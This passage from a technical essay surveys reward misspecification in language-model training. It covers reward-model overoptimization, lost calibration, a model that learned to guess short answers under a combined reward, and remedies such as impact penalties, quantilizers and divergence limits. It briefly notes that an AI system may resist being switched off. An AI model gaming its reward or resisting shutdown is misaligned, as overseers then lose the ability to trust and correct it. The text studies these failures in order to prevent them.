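DeepSeek also tested R1 at intermediate stages on benchmarks that its rewards didn't target. The figures below come from immediately before and after the first round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answering reasoning problems correctly and keeping to a single language.

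| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics, close to the rewarded tasks | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| IF-Eval | Following explicit instructions | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| CLUEWSC | Working out what Chinese pronouns refer to | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| SimpleQA | Recalling obscure facts | 17.8 | 28.2 |
| C-SimpleQA | Recalling facts in Chinese | 58.8 | 64.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Answers that a judge prefers, adjusted for length | 50.1 | 55.8 |
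| ArenaHard | Answers to hard requests that a judge prefers | 77.0 | 73.2 |

Mathematics improved by 15 points, while instruction-following and pronoun resolution barely changed. The only score that fell was ArenaHard, by about 4 points, and the other benchmark based on a judge's preferences rose. If these abilities competed for a fixed capacity, as tasks compete for a teacher's effort in the economic model, we would expect instruction-following and pronoun resolution to have fallen too. DeepSeek concludes that reinforcement learning on reasoning has a limited influence on how well a model satisfies users' preferences.

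The rise in factual recall is partly a recovery from an earlier loss, so it is not a clear case of an ignored component following the measured one. R1-Zero, which skipped the initial fine-tuning on readable examples, scored 30.3 on SimpleQA. That fine-tuning had probably lowered R1's score to 17.8, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. Comparing only the start and end of the process would miss both changes.

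R1-Zero's score of only 46.6 on IF-Eval doesn't show that training with a narrow reward made the model worse at following instructions. Base models generally follow instructions badly, so the score may have been low before training.

In the final round, DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety. It scored helpfulness only on the final summary that the user reads, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The ArenaHard score then rose from 75.6 to 92.3, as expected for a benchmark so close to the new reward. Factual recall rose from 24.9 to 30.1 on SimpleQA but fell from 66.9 to 63.7 on its Chinese counterpart, so a general label such as "factual accuracy" can cover several components that don't move together.

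### Stated confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. A reward for right answers alone doesn't depend on calibration. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer, and admitting ignorance gets no more than a confident mistake.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared this reward with one that also covers confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs for two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They used no KL penalty.

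To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. They also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count half, so a score of 0.5 means that confidence separates right from wrong no better than chance.

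| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | None (base model) | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets | Reward for right answers | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
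| Six other datasets | Reward for right answers and calibration | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. On HotpotQA, however, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 without any reward for calibration, and accuracy explains the drop. A model that always claims to be certain has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, which is 0.37 at 63 per cent accuracy, and a separation of exactly 0.5. Both figures match the table. On the six other datasets, the same rule gives a calibration error of 0.46, which also matches the reported result.

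The trained model seems to have stated near-total confidence in almost every answer. Before training, its average stated confidence was probably about 93 per cent, assuming it was overconfident at every level. Its confidence rose slightly with training and lost the little information it had contained. Calibration improved on HotpotQA only because more answers were right. On the other datasets accuracy hardly changed, so the same rise in confidence increased the calibration error.

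The mathematics results follow the same pattern. Training on right answers alone raised accuracy from 56.1 to 72.9 per cent and reduced calibration error from 0.39 to 0.26, but calibration error on unrelated questions rose from 0.45 to 0.49.

Even the deterioration on other datasets is less certain than it looks, because Damani and colleagues asked the two models for their confidence in different ways. They prompted the base model to include a confidence level. For the trained model, they added a sentence to the finished answer and let the model fill in the number. When they instead told the trained model to analyse its uncertainty first, its error on the other datasets was 0.39, almost the same as the base model's 0.40, so the apparent harm from training is about as large as the effect of changing the prompt.

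The control run gives much stronger evidence. It used the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals its true chance p of being right, where the score is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that chance accurately. A logarithmic penalty, which is also standard in forecasting, would not always favor the most likely answer. Under that penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0.

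With the calibration term, calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.03 and accuracy was 62.1 per cent, less than a point below the run without it. In mathematics, accuracy was 72.7 per cent with the term and 72.9 per cent without it. A model can thus be well calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy, so the model rewarded only for right answers neglected calibration even though the two barely competed, unlike in the switch to English.

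The control run also used a different prompt, with an instruction to write an analysis of the model's uncertainty, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Without that analysis at test time, the control model's error on HotpotQA was still only 0.09, while adding the analysis to the ordinary model reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The ordinary model's answers still contained signs of whether they were right, but its stated confidence didn't reflect them. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge, from the questions and the ordinary model's answers, whether each answer was right. On HotpotQA, the second model's confidence had an error of 0.07 and a separation of 0.66.

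### Optimising a reward model too hard

In these examples, a program could check the rewarded quality directly. With a learned reward model, even the quality it is supposed to measure can decline while the score rises. The classic demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. Because the judge was a model, they could measure the gold score at every level of optimisation.

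The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, the proxies between 3 million and 3 billion, and the language model 1.2 billion. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

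The formulas also give an estimate of how far optimisation can go past the peak before the gold score falls below its starting value. For best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it returns at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. The second formula implies that the model would then have to pass about 74 nats to be worse than at the start. Under both formulas, losses eventually grow without limit, but this extrapolates far beyond most of the data.

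Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score the model reached at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the decline in the gold score to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and compares it to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted features. The comparison is plausible, since the proxy reward models had blind spots, as all reward models do. But the gold score is a single number, so its fall doesn't show which quality declined or whether the proxy ignored it. The answers might have become less accurate, too long, or slightly worse in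 several ways. The gold score also comes from a model rather than from people, and the two reward models may share errors that comparing their scores wouldn't reveal.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall for methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's preferences between answers as the gold measure. The formula for reinforcement learning fits these results, but a quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Less capable models learned to rely more heavily on length, but excessive length doesn't fully explain the decline, because correcting the objective for length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse.

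To test their limit on the true reward, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that each proxy could produce rose in line with the square root of log M, which increases by only about 40 per cent when M grows 500-fold over that range. The pattern persisted even when random noise reversed a third of the comparisons.

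These results are a best case, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to decide where to stop, which a developer normally can't do. They also selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged model, so their data can't show what happens when training itself produces new kinds of answer.

DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training round, because it had found that more steps with them could lead the model to exploit the reward model.

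*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a model that searched for information and earned separate points for searching often, citing sources and using the right format. The reward rose to about 0.50, while the share of held-out questions that the model answered exactly right fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Doubling the permitted length of its output didn't help, so the guide concludes that the reward's structure caused the decline. The test does make the length limit an unlikely cause, but testing the effect of the reward's structure would require a run with a differently structured reward.

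Training on a flawed reward can affect the true reward in several ways. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy does no harm if it differs from the true reward only by a constant. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the beginning, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. An early rise or fall is therefore weak evidence about what happens later in training.

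The quality that people care about can also stay the same while the score rises. The same work describes a 2026 experiment by Wahi, which revised a model's prompt instead of its weights. One revision raised the agreement between the model's explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, because the model copied the reference explanations' vocabulary. Its precision in identifying defects didn't improve, so anyone who relied on the explanations would have wrongly concluded that the model had become much better.

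### What a decisive experiment needs

A single measurement after training can't show what training changed. If a finished model writes programs that pass every automatic test but that no maintainer would accept, the reward differs from the goal, but the model may have written equally poor code before training. The experiment has to measure the same quality before training and at several points during it, with the same questions and prompts. The calibration results show how much it matters to keep the prompts the same.

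A study of an unrewarded quality also needs a control run that starts from the same model and adds a reward for that quality. Comparing the two runs after the same number of steps shows whether a reward could have protected the quality. Comparing them on the originally rewarded quality shows whether protecting the neglected quality reduces it, and so whether gains in the rewarded quality depended on losing the neglected one or the neglected one merely drifted. Damani and colleagues have such a control, but they compare the two rewards only on the finished models. DeepSeek's table covers several stages, but each stage changed the data or the training method as well as the reward.

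A second kind of control detects changes that would have happened anyway. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) changes a reward model, trains a language model on the changed version, and compares the result with a "placebo" run from the same parent model. The first batch of experiments covers six parent models, and two further batches cover three each. With a weak KL penalty, the gold score fell in both compared arms, regardless of the direction of the reward change. A researcher who ran only one arm could easily have blamed the change for a decline that also occurred without it.

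The same experiments show why two measurements aren't enough. In one arm with a particularly weak penalty, the model at first added a little formatting. After about 150 steps it began to remove formatting quickly, while its answers grew until they reached the length limit. Comparing the start of training with step 100 would suggest that the change in reward increases formatting, while comparing the start with the end would suggest that it reduces formatting.

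## Ways to protect components nobody named

DeepSeek rewarded its model for keeping to one language, and Damani and colleagues rewarded theirs for calibration. Each reward protected a quality that training had otherwise neglected, but somebody had to notice the neglect first. Designers can't list everything people care about, so a harder test of any remedy is whether it protects components they didn't think of.

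### Adding terms to the reward

In the recommender example, a proxy that counts revenue and engagement leads to a true utility of 14.1, below the 17 of the chronological ranking. If the designers add diversity to the proxy, the three named features end at about 5.77 each and utility reaches 17.3, slightly above the chronological ranking. Community well-being still falls to zero because the proxy omits it. Neth similarly points out that even if designers require good results on every proxy in a set, the set can leave out whatever nobody can measure.

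Adding terms to a reward can also damage what it already covers. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for an answer shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). The results below are for Qwen3-4B, an openly available model.

| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length (tokens) | Answers both correct and short |
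|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Average of correctness and brevity | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| The smaller of the two | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

When trained on the average of the two rewards, the model stopped reasoning and just guessed an answer. The reward included correctness throughout, so this is not a case of omission.

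Li and colleagues explain the collapse with a simple model of two strategies. The first always earns the brevity point and is correct with probability η. The second earns the brevity point with probability η and is correct with probability η + (1 − η)ρ, where ρ reflects how often an attempt to solve the problem succeeds. Under the average of the two rewards, the first strategy leads by

½(1 − η)(1 − ρ),

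which is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, for example, the first strategy averages 0.55 points and the second 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that training then converges to the first strategy from any starting mix, if average updates replace the random ones. If correctness really deserves a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the true utility of the first strategy is 0.19, compared with 0.83 for the second.

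Reducing the weight on brevity can fail because the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), rescales rewards. It samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and four are short. If brevity has weight w, the short answers get a reward of w and the others get 0. Rescaling turns these rewards into +1 and −1, however small w is, so reducing the weight has no effect on the hardest questions. In another test, Li and colleagues replaced brevity with a reward for negative final answers, imitating a faulty grader. Qwen3-1.7B ended up giving almost only negative answers at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5, while Qwen3-4B did not at a weight of 0.1.

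The rule that takes the smaller of the two rewards gives credit only for answers that are both correct and short. The model in the last row of the table scores 33.2 per cent under this rule, while the model trained on the rule scores only 20.5 per cent because it settled on guessing before it found a better solution.

The last row shows the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, a gate that makes one reward conditional on the other:

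R = R₁(1 + λR₂)/(1 + λ),

where R₁ is 1 for a correct answer, R₂ is 1 for a short one, and both are 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct one ½ and a short correct one 1. To decide which reward should come first, they briefly train on each reward alone and pick the one that moves the model least, measured by KL divergence per token. This picked correctness in every setting they tested, though they note that a small movement does not guarantee agreement with the true reward.

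The gate protects one named quality from another. If nobody rewards explanations that a student can follow, neither reward changes when they disappear, and the pressure to be brief may make them disappear faster.

### Holding everything else constant

A more general approach is to forbid changes to whatever the proxy ignores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works in their model if the optimiser can keep every ignored feature at its starting value. They define the proxy as f(m) = u(m, z⁰), where u is the true utility, m is the measured features and z⁰ is the starting values of the ignored ones. With the ignored features fixed, every state the optimiser can reach has the form (m, z⁰). Its proxy score therefore equals its true utility, so raising the proxy score also raises true utility (their Proposition 2).

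In the recommender example, revenue and engagement can then use only the 7 spare units, so utility rises from 17 to about 18.5 and stops there. The system cannot reach the best feasible state, (5, 5, 5, 5), because that would require giving up some diversity and well-being. If the system had started with no spare units, it could not have improved anything by raising revenue and engagement together.

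The proof works only if the ignored features are frozen and the measured features are traded off correctly, since a proxy that weights features wrongly can do harm even if it omits none. It also assumes that the optimiser knows which features to freeze. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is difficult to avoid affecting "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

Impact penalties replace the list of frozen features with a general measure of change. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times the difference between the actual state s and a baseline state b. In *Penalizing Side Effects using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues measure the difference by what the agent can no longer reach:

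D(s, b) = (1/N)·Σ max(0, reach(b, x) − reach(s, x)).

The sum runs over all N possible states x. The quantity reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already at x, 0 if it can never get there from s, and between 0 and 1 if getting there takes time. Without discounting, it is 1 for every state the agent can eventually reach.

In a simple example, a robot can be in either of two rooms, and a vase is either intact or broken. There are four states, and the robot can reach all of them while the vase is intact. After the vase breaks, the robot can reach only two, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. Walking into the other room has no penalty because the robot can walk back. The formula has no term for vases, so it would protect one that the designer had forgotten, but only if the state description distinguishes a broken vase from an intact one. If the description records only the robot's position, the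 penalty for breaking the vase is zero.

Without discounting, the penalty also excludes damage that the agent could repair. In the happiness and beauty example, an optimiser that can move freely through the feasible set can always return to its starting state. Reducing beauty to zero therefore incurs no penalty, even if the optimiser never restores it. Discounting adds a penalty for the time the repair would take, but this penalty may be small.

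Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), uses a set of auxiliary rewards instead. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward of type i that the agent could obtain if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward alone. Apart from a scaling factor, the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ·Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

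where ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty applies to any change in what the agent could achieve, including an improvement, so it also discourages gaining power. In small simulated worlds, randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effects that Turner and colleagues tested, although these rewards contained no information about what the designers wanted.

Even random rewards must be functions of some chosen variables. Suppose they depend only on Px, where P represents the agent's camera. If the agent breaks a vase off camera and this never affects a later image, every Qᵢ stays the same and the penalty is zero. Impact penalties can therefore protect features that nobody named, but only if those features affect the variables used to compute the rewards.

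If the baseline b is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway, such as people moving their own furniture. If b is the state that would have resulted from complete inaction, the agent may undo its own good work. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back so that it breaks as it would have without the agent. Both methods can remove this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. The weight λ also needs tuning, because too small a weight permits damage and too large a weight makes the agent do nothing.

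### Changing the proxy along the way

People could keep revising the list of measured features instead of freezing the ignored ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this using each feature's sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources. In the recommender example, sensitivity equals 1/(2xᵢ), which at the start is 0.25 for revenue and engagement, 0.083 for diversity and 0.071 for well-being. The proxy with revenue and engagement is a good choice at first because another unit of resources adds the most utility there.

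Choosing good features is not enough if the optimiser can waste resources. For example, it might raise revenue by a tiny amount ε while lowering well-being at a rate of 1/ε, and the proxy score would still rise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that, without further assumptions, the best guaranteed result is zero gain, achieved by switching the system off immediately (Proposition 3).

Theorem 3 assumes an efficient optimiser, meaning one that never moves to a state if another feasible state has at least as high a proxy score, changes no feature by more and changes at least one by less. Suppose the proxy can include only J features, and these are the J with strictly the highest sensitivities. Then, within some distance of the starting state, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility, because ignored features lose resources only to features where those resources add more utility.

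By Proposition 4, people can chain such steps by reviewing the state at regular intervals and choosing the J most sensitive features again each time. True utility keeps rising as long as the system can't leave the safe neighbourhood between reviews. A system with speed below ε moves less than εδ in an interval of length δ, so a faster system needs more frequent reviews.

Suppose the recommender takes resources from diversity and well-being in proportion. The guarantee lasts until revenue, engagement and diversity are all about 4.79, where their sensitivities are equal. Utility is then 19.95, close to the maximum of 20. If revenue and engagement each rise by 0.5 an hour, utility falls back to 17 about four hours later. If people review the system once a day, it will reach the proxy's maximum, where utility is 14.1, before the next review.

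Combining revision with frozen features removes the speed limit. In Proposition 5, the proxy consists of the most and least sensitive features, and all others stay constant. The optimiser exchanges resources between these two, then people choose a new pair. If u is concave and c is convex, the process converges to the best feasible state. The recommender reaches that state in four rounds.

| Features in the proxy | State afterwards | True utility |
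|---|---|---|
| (start) | (2, 2, 6, 7) | 17 |
| Revenue and well-being | (5.48, 2, 6, 5.48) | 18.95 |
| Engagement and diversity | (5.48, 4.47, 4.47, 5.48) | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement | (5, 5, 4.47, 5.48) | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Every feature enters the proxy at some point, including community well-being, which the designers had left out because it was hard to measure. Neth objects that this assumes away the original problem. If people can measure every feature, it is unclear why they need a proxy. They must also know the sensitivities, which depend on the true utility, and hold constant features they may be unable to observe.

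A partial answer is that choosing the pair requires only a ranking. Someone may be able to judge that a platform has neglected its users' well-being without being able to measure it, though the optimiser would still need a usable measure once well-being entered the proxy. But nobody can rank a feature that nobody has thought of. Under Proposition 5, such a feature is safe only if the optimiser happens to keep it constant, and under Proposition 4 it may keep losing resources through every revision.

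### Optimising less

Neth suggests a less demanding strategy, "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, optimise it until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. They don't need to know which feature is declining, or even that it exists, as long as they can tell whether true utility is rising or falling. In the recommender example, stopping at the first decline would give a utility of about 19.97.

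Neth lists several ways this can fail. True utility may fall from the start, so the strategy doesn't guarantee an improvement. People may misjudge the trend, or mistake damage from an unrelated cause for damage from the proxy. An AI system may also resist being switched off. Delayed effects are a particular problem. In the control example where x₂ grows by 10 per cent a step, the controller acts only at the first step, moving x₂ to −1. It takes about 25 more steps for x₂ to reach −10, and switching the controller off at that point changes nothing.

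*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a stopping rule that doesn't rely on observing the true reward. The paper represents each policy as a vector η that records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The expected total reward is the inner product of η and the reward vector R, and the possible values of η form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Training on a proxy reward moves η in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a side, then along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy. This change of direction can make the true reward fall.

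Suppose that the angle between the true reward and the proxy is at most θ (after projecting both onto the space that contains the polytope). If the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward is at most φ + θ. The true reward can't fall as long as this sum is at most 90 degrees, which is the same as

cos φ ≥ sin θ.

Here cos φ is the proxy gain per unit of distance, as a fraction of the maximum gain, which comes from moving straight towards the proxy. With θ = 30 degrees, training should stop when the gain drops below half the maximum. Under steepest ascent the gain per unit of distance never rises again, so stopping the first time this happens loses nothing.

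The rule also works in the disc x² + y² ≤ 2 with true utility x + y and proxy x, where θ is 45 degrees. From (0, 1), the search moves right until it meets the edge at (1, 1). Continuing along the edge would raise x at only 0.71 times the previous rate, and that rate would keep falling, so the search stops at (1, 1), where true utility is highest.

In simulations with many small environments and reward functions, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because the rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ could decline, even though most of the others would usually have kept rising.

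This guarantee still holds if the proxy omits a forgotten component, provided θ is large enough to allow for it. Suppose n equally important features correspond to perpendicular directions and the proxy contains k of them. Then cos θ = √(k/n), and under the rule the gain must stay above √(1 − k/n) of its maximum. This threshold is 71 per cent for two features out of four and 99.5 per cent for ten out of a thousand, where training must stop at almost the first change of direction.

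Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle θ from the training data or by asking experts to judge outcomes. Experts who share the designers' blind spot will underestimate it. If the true reward lies outside the estimated angle, the result may be as bad as with no stopping rule.

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016), are another way to limit optimisation. A quantilizer starts with a reference distribution p₀ over actions, such as those a careful person might take. It ranks these actions by proxy score and chooses at random, in proportion to p₀, from the top fraction q.

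No action can then be more than 1/q times as likely as under p₀. If harm(a) is the harm from action a, with no negative values, it follows that

E[harm] = Σ p(a)·harm(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ p₀(a)·harm(a).

For q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times the reference's. If the reference causes a serious accident once in 100,000 tasks, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 1,000 tasks. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the quantilizer's average score is about 2.67 standard deviations above the reference average.

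The proof works for any harm function, so nobody has to name the component at risk, but the reference distribution has to be very safe. With q = 0.01, a reference that causes accidents in 2 per cent of tasks gives a bound of 200 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Repeated choices also weaken the bound, because ten successive choices at the same q can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the reference. The whole sequence may therefore be dangerous even if each action looks ordinary. Choosing among complete plans avoids this, but requires a reference distribution over plans.

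Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. The chosen answer can be harmful only if at least one of the n samples is, so harm is at most n times as likely as in a single sample from the reference.

### Staying close to a reference distribution

A penalty for departing from the reference distribution discourages large changes to every component, named or not. At its optimum, a KL penalty leaves the distribution of the ignored component unchanged for each value of the measured one. Unlike a quantilizer, however, it does not cap how many times more likely a rare harm can become. Raising the chance of an accident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 requires a KL divergence of only about 0.83 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 allows at most 1 in 1,000, although its own divergence is about 4.6 nats. If the accident raises the proxy score enough, a KL penalty can therefore permit a disaster while the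 divergence is small, and heavy-tailed scores make this worse.

The chi-squared divergence is stricter. It is defined as

χ² = E₀[(p/p₀ − 1)²],

where E₀ is the average under the reference. The same accident would require a χ² of about 1,000. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any quantity h changes by at most σₕ√χ², where σₕ is its standard deviation under the reference. If χ² is at most 1, then no feature can move by more than one standard deviation on average, including features that nobody has thought of.

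How well this protection works depends on the reference. If a company trains a sales assistant to stay close to how its current staff behave, and the staff often mislead customers, the penalty preserves that habit. A feature that varies widely under the reference has a large σₕ, so it may change a lot despite the penalty. If developers keep replacing the reference with the latest model, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, small permitted changes can add up to a large one.

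A policy also has to stay close to the reference policy in the right distribution. A car that steers almost exactly like a careful driver at each moment may slowly drift off the road, because small differences in actions can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) therefore applies the chi-squared penalty to how often a policy takes each action in each state, a method called occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

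### Planning for several possible rewards

The remaining methods treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues start from the observation that designers choose a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. If w is a list of true weights and w′ the designer's proxy weights, they assume that

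P(w′ | w) ∝ e^(β·V(w′, w)).

V(w′, w) is the true reward, under w, of the behaviour that w′ produces in the training environment, and β represents how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w.

Their main example is a robot whose designer specified rewards for crossing grass and dirt but never considered lava. The training environment had no lava, so lava's weight had no effect on V, and the designer's choice of rewards gives no information about that weight. If it could initially have been anything from −10 to 10, it still can be. This is the same gap as in the linear score with x₂ always at 0, except that the robot now represents uncertainty about the weight instead of picking an arbitrary value.

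A robot that is uncertain about the weight of lava but maximises expected reward will still cross it to shorten its route, because the possible weights average to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a risk-averse planner, which gives more importance to the bad possibilities. This works even if the designer never thought of lava, provided the robot's features distinguish lava from dirt. However, the robot will also avoid harmless or useful things it hasn't met before.

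Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. Let R be the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. With the same rescaling, the true reward can be written as

rR + √(1 − r²)·H,

where H also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with R. H stands for everything of value that the proxy misses, whether or not anyone can name it.

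In the worst case, H falls as much as the change of policy allows. The change in the distribution has a squared size of χ². The part that accounts for the rise in R has a squared size of E[R]², where E is the average under the new policy, so the rest can lower H by at most √(χ² − E[R]²). The new policy therefore raises the true reward by at least

r·E[R] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E[R]²).

Liu and colleagues train a policy to maximise this lower bound. ORPO penalises all of √χ², including the part of the change that the rise in the proxy requires. If we interpret r as cos θ and divide the bound by it, the new penalty has weight tan θ, the same weight as in a worst-case objective that Karwowski and colleagues derive from the angle between two rewards.

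For example, let R be +1 for half of the reference outcomes and −1 for the other half, and let r = 0.7. A policy that keeps all the +1 outcomes in their original proportions has E[R] = 1 and χ² = 1. The second term is zero, so the true reward rises by at least 0.7 standard deviations. A policy that keeps only a particular half of the +1 outcomes has the same proxy score, but its χ² is 3. The bound is then about −0.31, so the true reward might fall, because whatever the proxy ignores may be worse in that half.

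Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, tomato watering in a small grid world, and language-model training. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy counts infections, the severity of restrictions and sudden policy changes, but omits political costs, which the true reward weights as heavily as infections. They set r to 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for insulin, and 0.4 for the other two. The method achieved better worst-case rewards than ORPO while staying competitive on the true reward.

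One would expect a method that optimises the worst case to have a better worst case. A more informative test used 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlation levels, for traffic and the pandemic. Across a wide range of these levels, the new method scored higher on average and varied less than ORPO. Liu and colleagues had trained each policy at a single value of r, so the test also covers cases where the true correlation differs from the one designers assumed.

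A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did better than the general version when the list of features was correct, but its performance declined when the true reward included features missing in training, whereas the general version lost very little. Specifying the possible rewards in more detail therefore improves the result but reduces protection against forgotten features.

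The guarantee depends on r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues chose the value whose policy had the best worst-case result, but they acknowledge that when r is unknown, it is unclear which worst case matters. The guarantee also covers only situations that the reference policy visits, because the correlation puts no limit on the true reward elsewhere. Both methods rely on a classifier to detect when the new policy leaves those situations. The original ORPO trained this classifier too little, and its policies still entered situations that the reference policy had never visited. More training reduced this and improved ORPO's worst-case results, so some of the new method's advantage over the original ORPO probably comes from better detection.

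The table compares what each remedy requires with what it offers in return.

| Remedy | Assumes | Guarantees | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reward terms | People can name and measure each quality | Nothing for unnamed components | New terms can displace old ones |
| Gated rewards | One named reward deserves priority | No credit for the others without the first | 3 to 5 points of accuracy in the mathematics tests |
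| Holding the rest constant | The optimiser can freeze every ignored feature | Any proxy gain is a true gain | No exchanges with ignored features, even good ones |
| Impact penalties | The chosen variables register the damage | No general bound on the loss of true utility | Also discourages useful changes |
| Updating the proxy | Known sensitivities; a slow, efficient optimiser | True utility rises between reviews | Frequent reviews and measurements |
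| Updating the proxy and freezing the rest | Known sensitivities; every feature measurable and freezable; concave u, convex c | Convergence to the best feasible state | Measuring what the proxy was meant to avoid measuring |
| "Chill optimization" | People notice a decline in time and can stop the system | Optimisation ends once they notice the decline | Further gains from the proxy |
| Early stopping | True reward within a known angle of the proxy | True reward never falls during training | 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average in simulations |
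| Quantilizer | A reference that very rarely does harm | Expected harm at most 1/q times the reference's | Lower proxy scores; weaker over repeated choices |
| KL penalty | A good reference and light-tailed scores | At the optimum, ignored components keep their distribution for each value of the measured ones | Keeps the reference's faults; rare harms can grow |
| Chi-squared limit | A good reference that covers the relevant situations | No average moves by more than σₕ√χ² | Keeps the reference's faults; rules out new behaviour |
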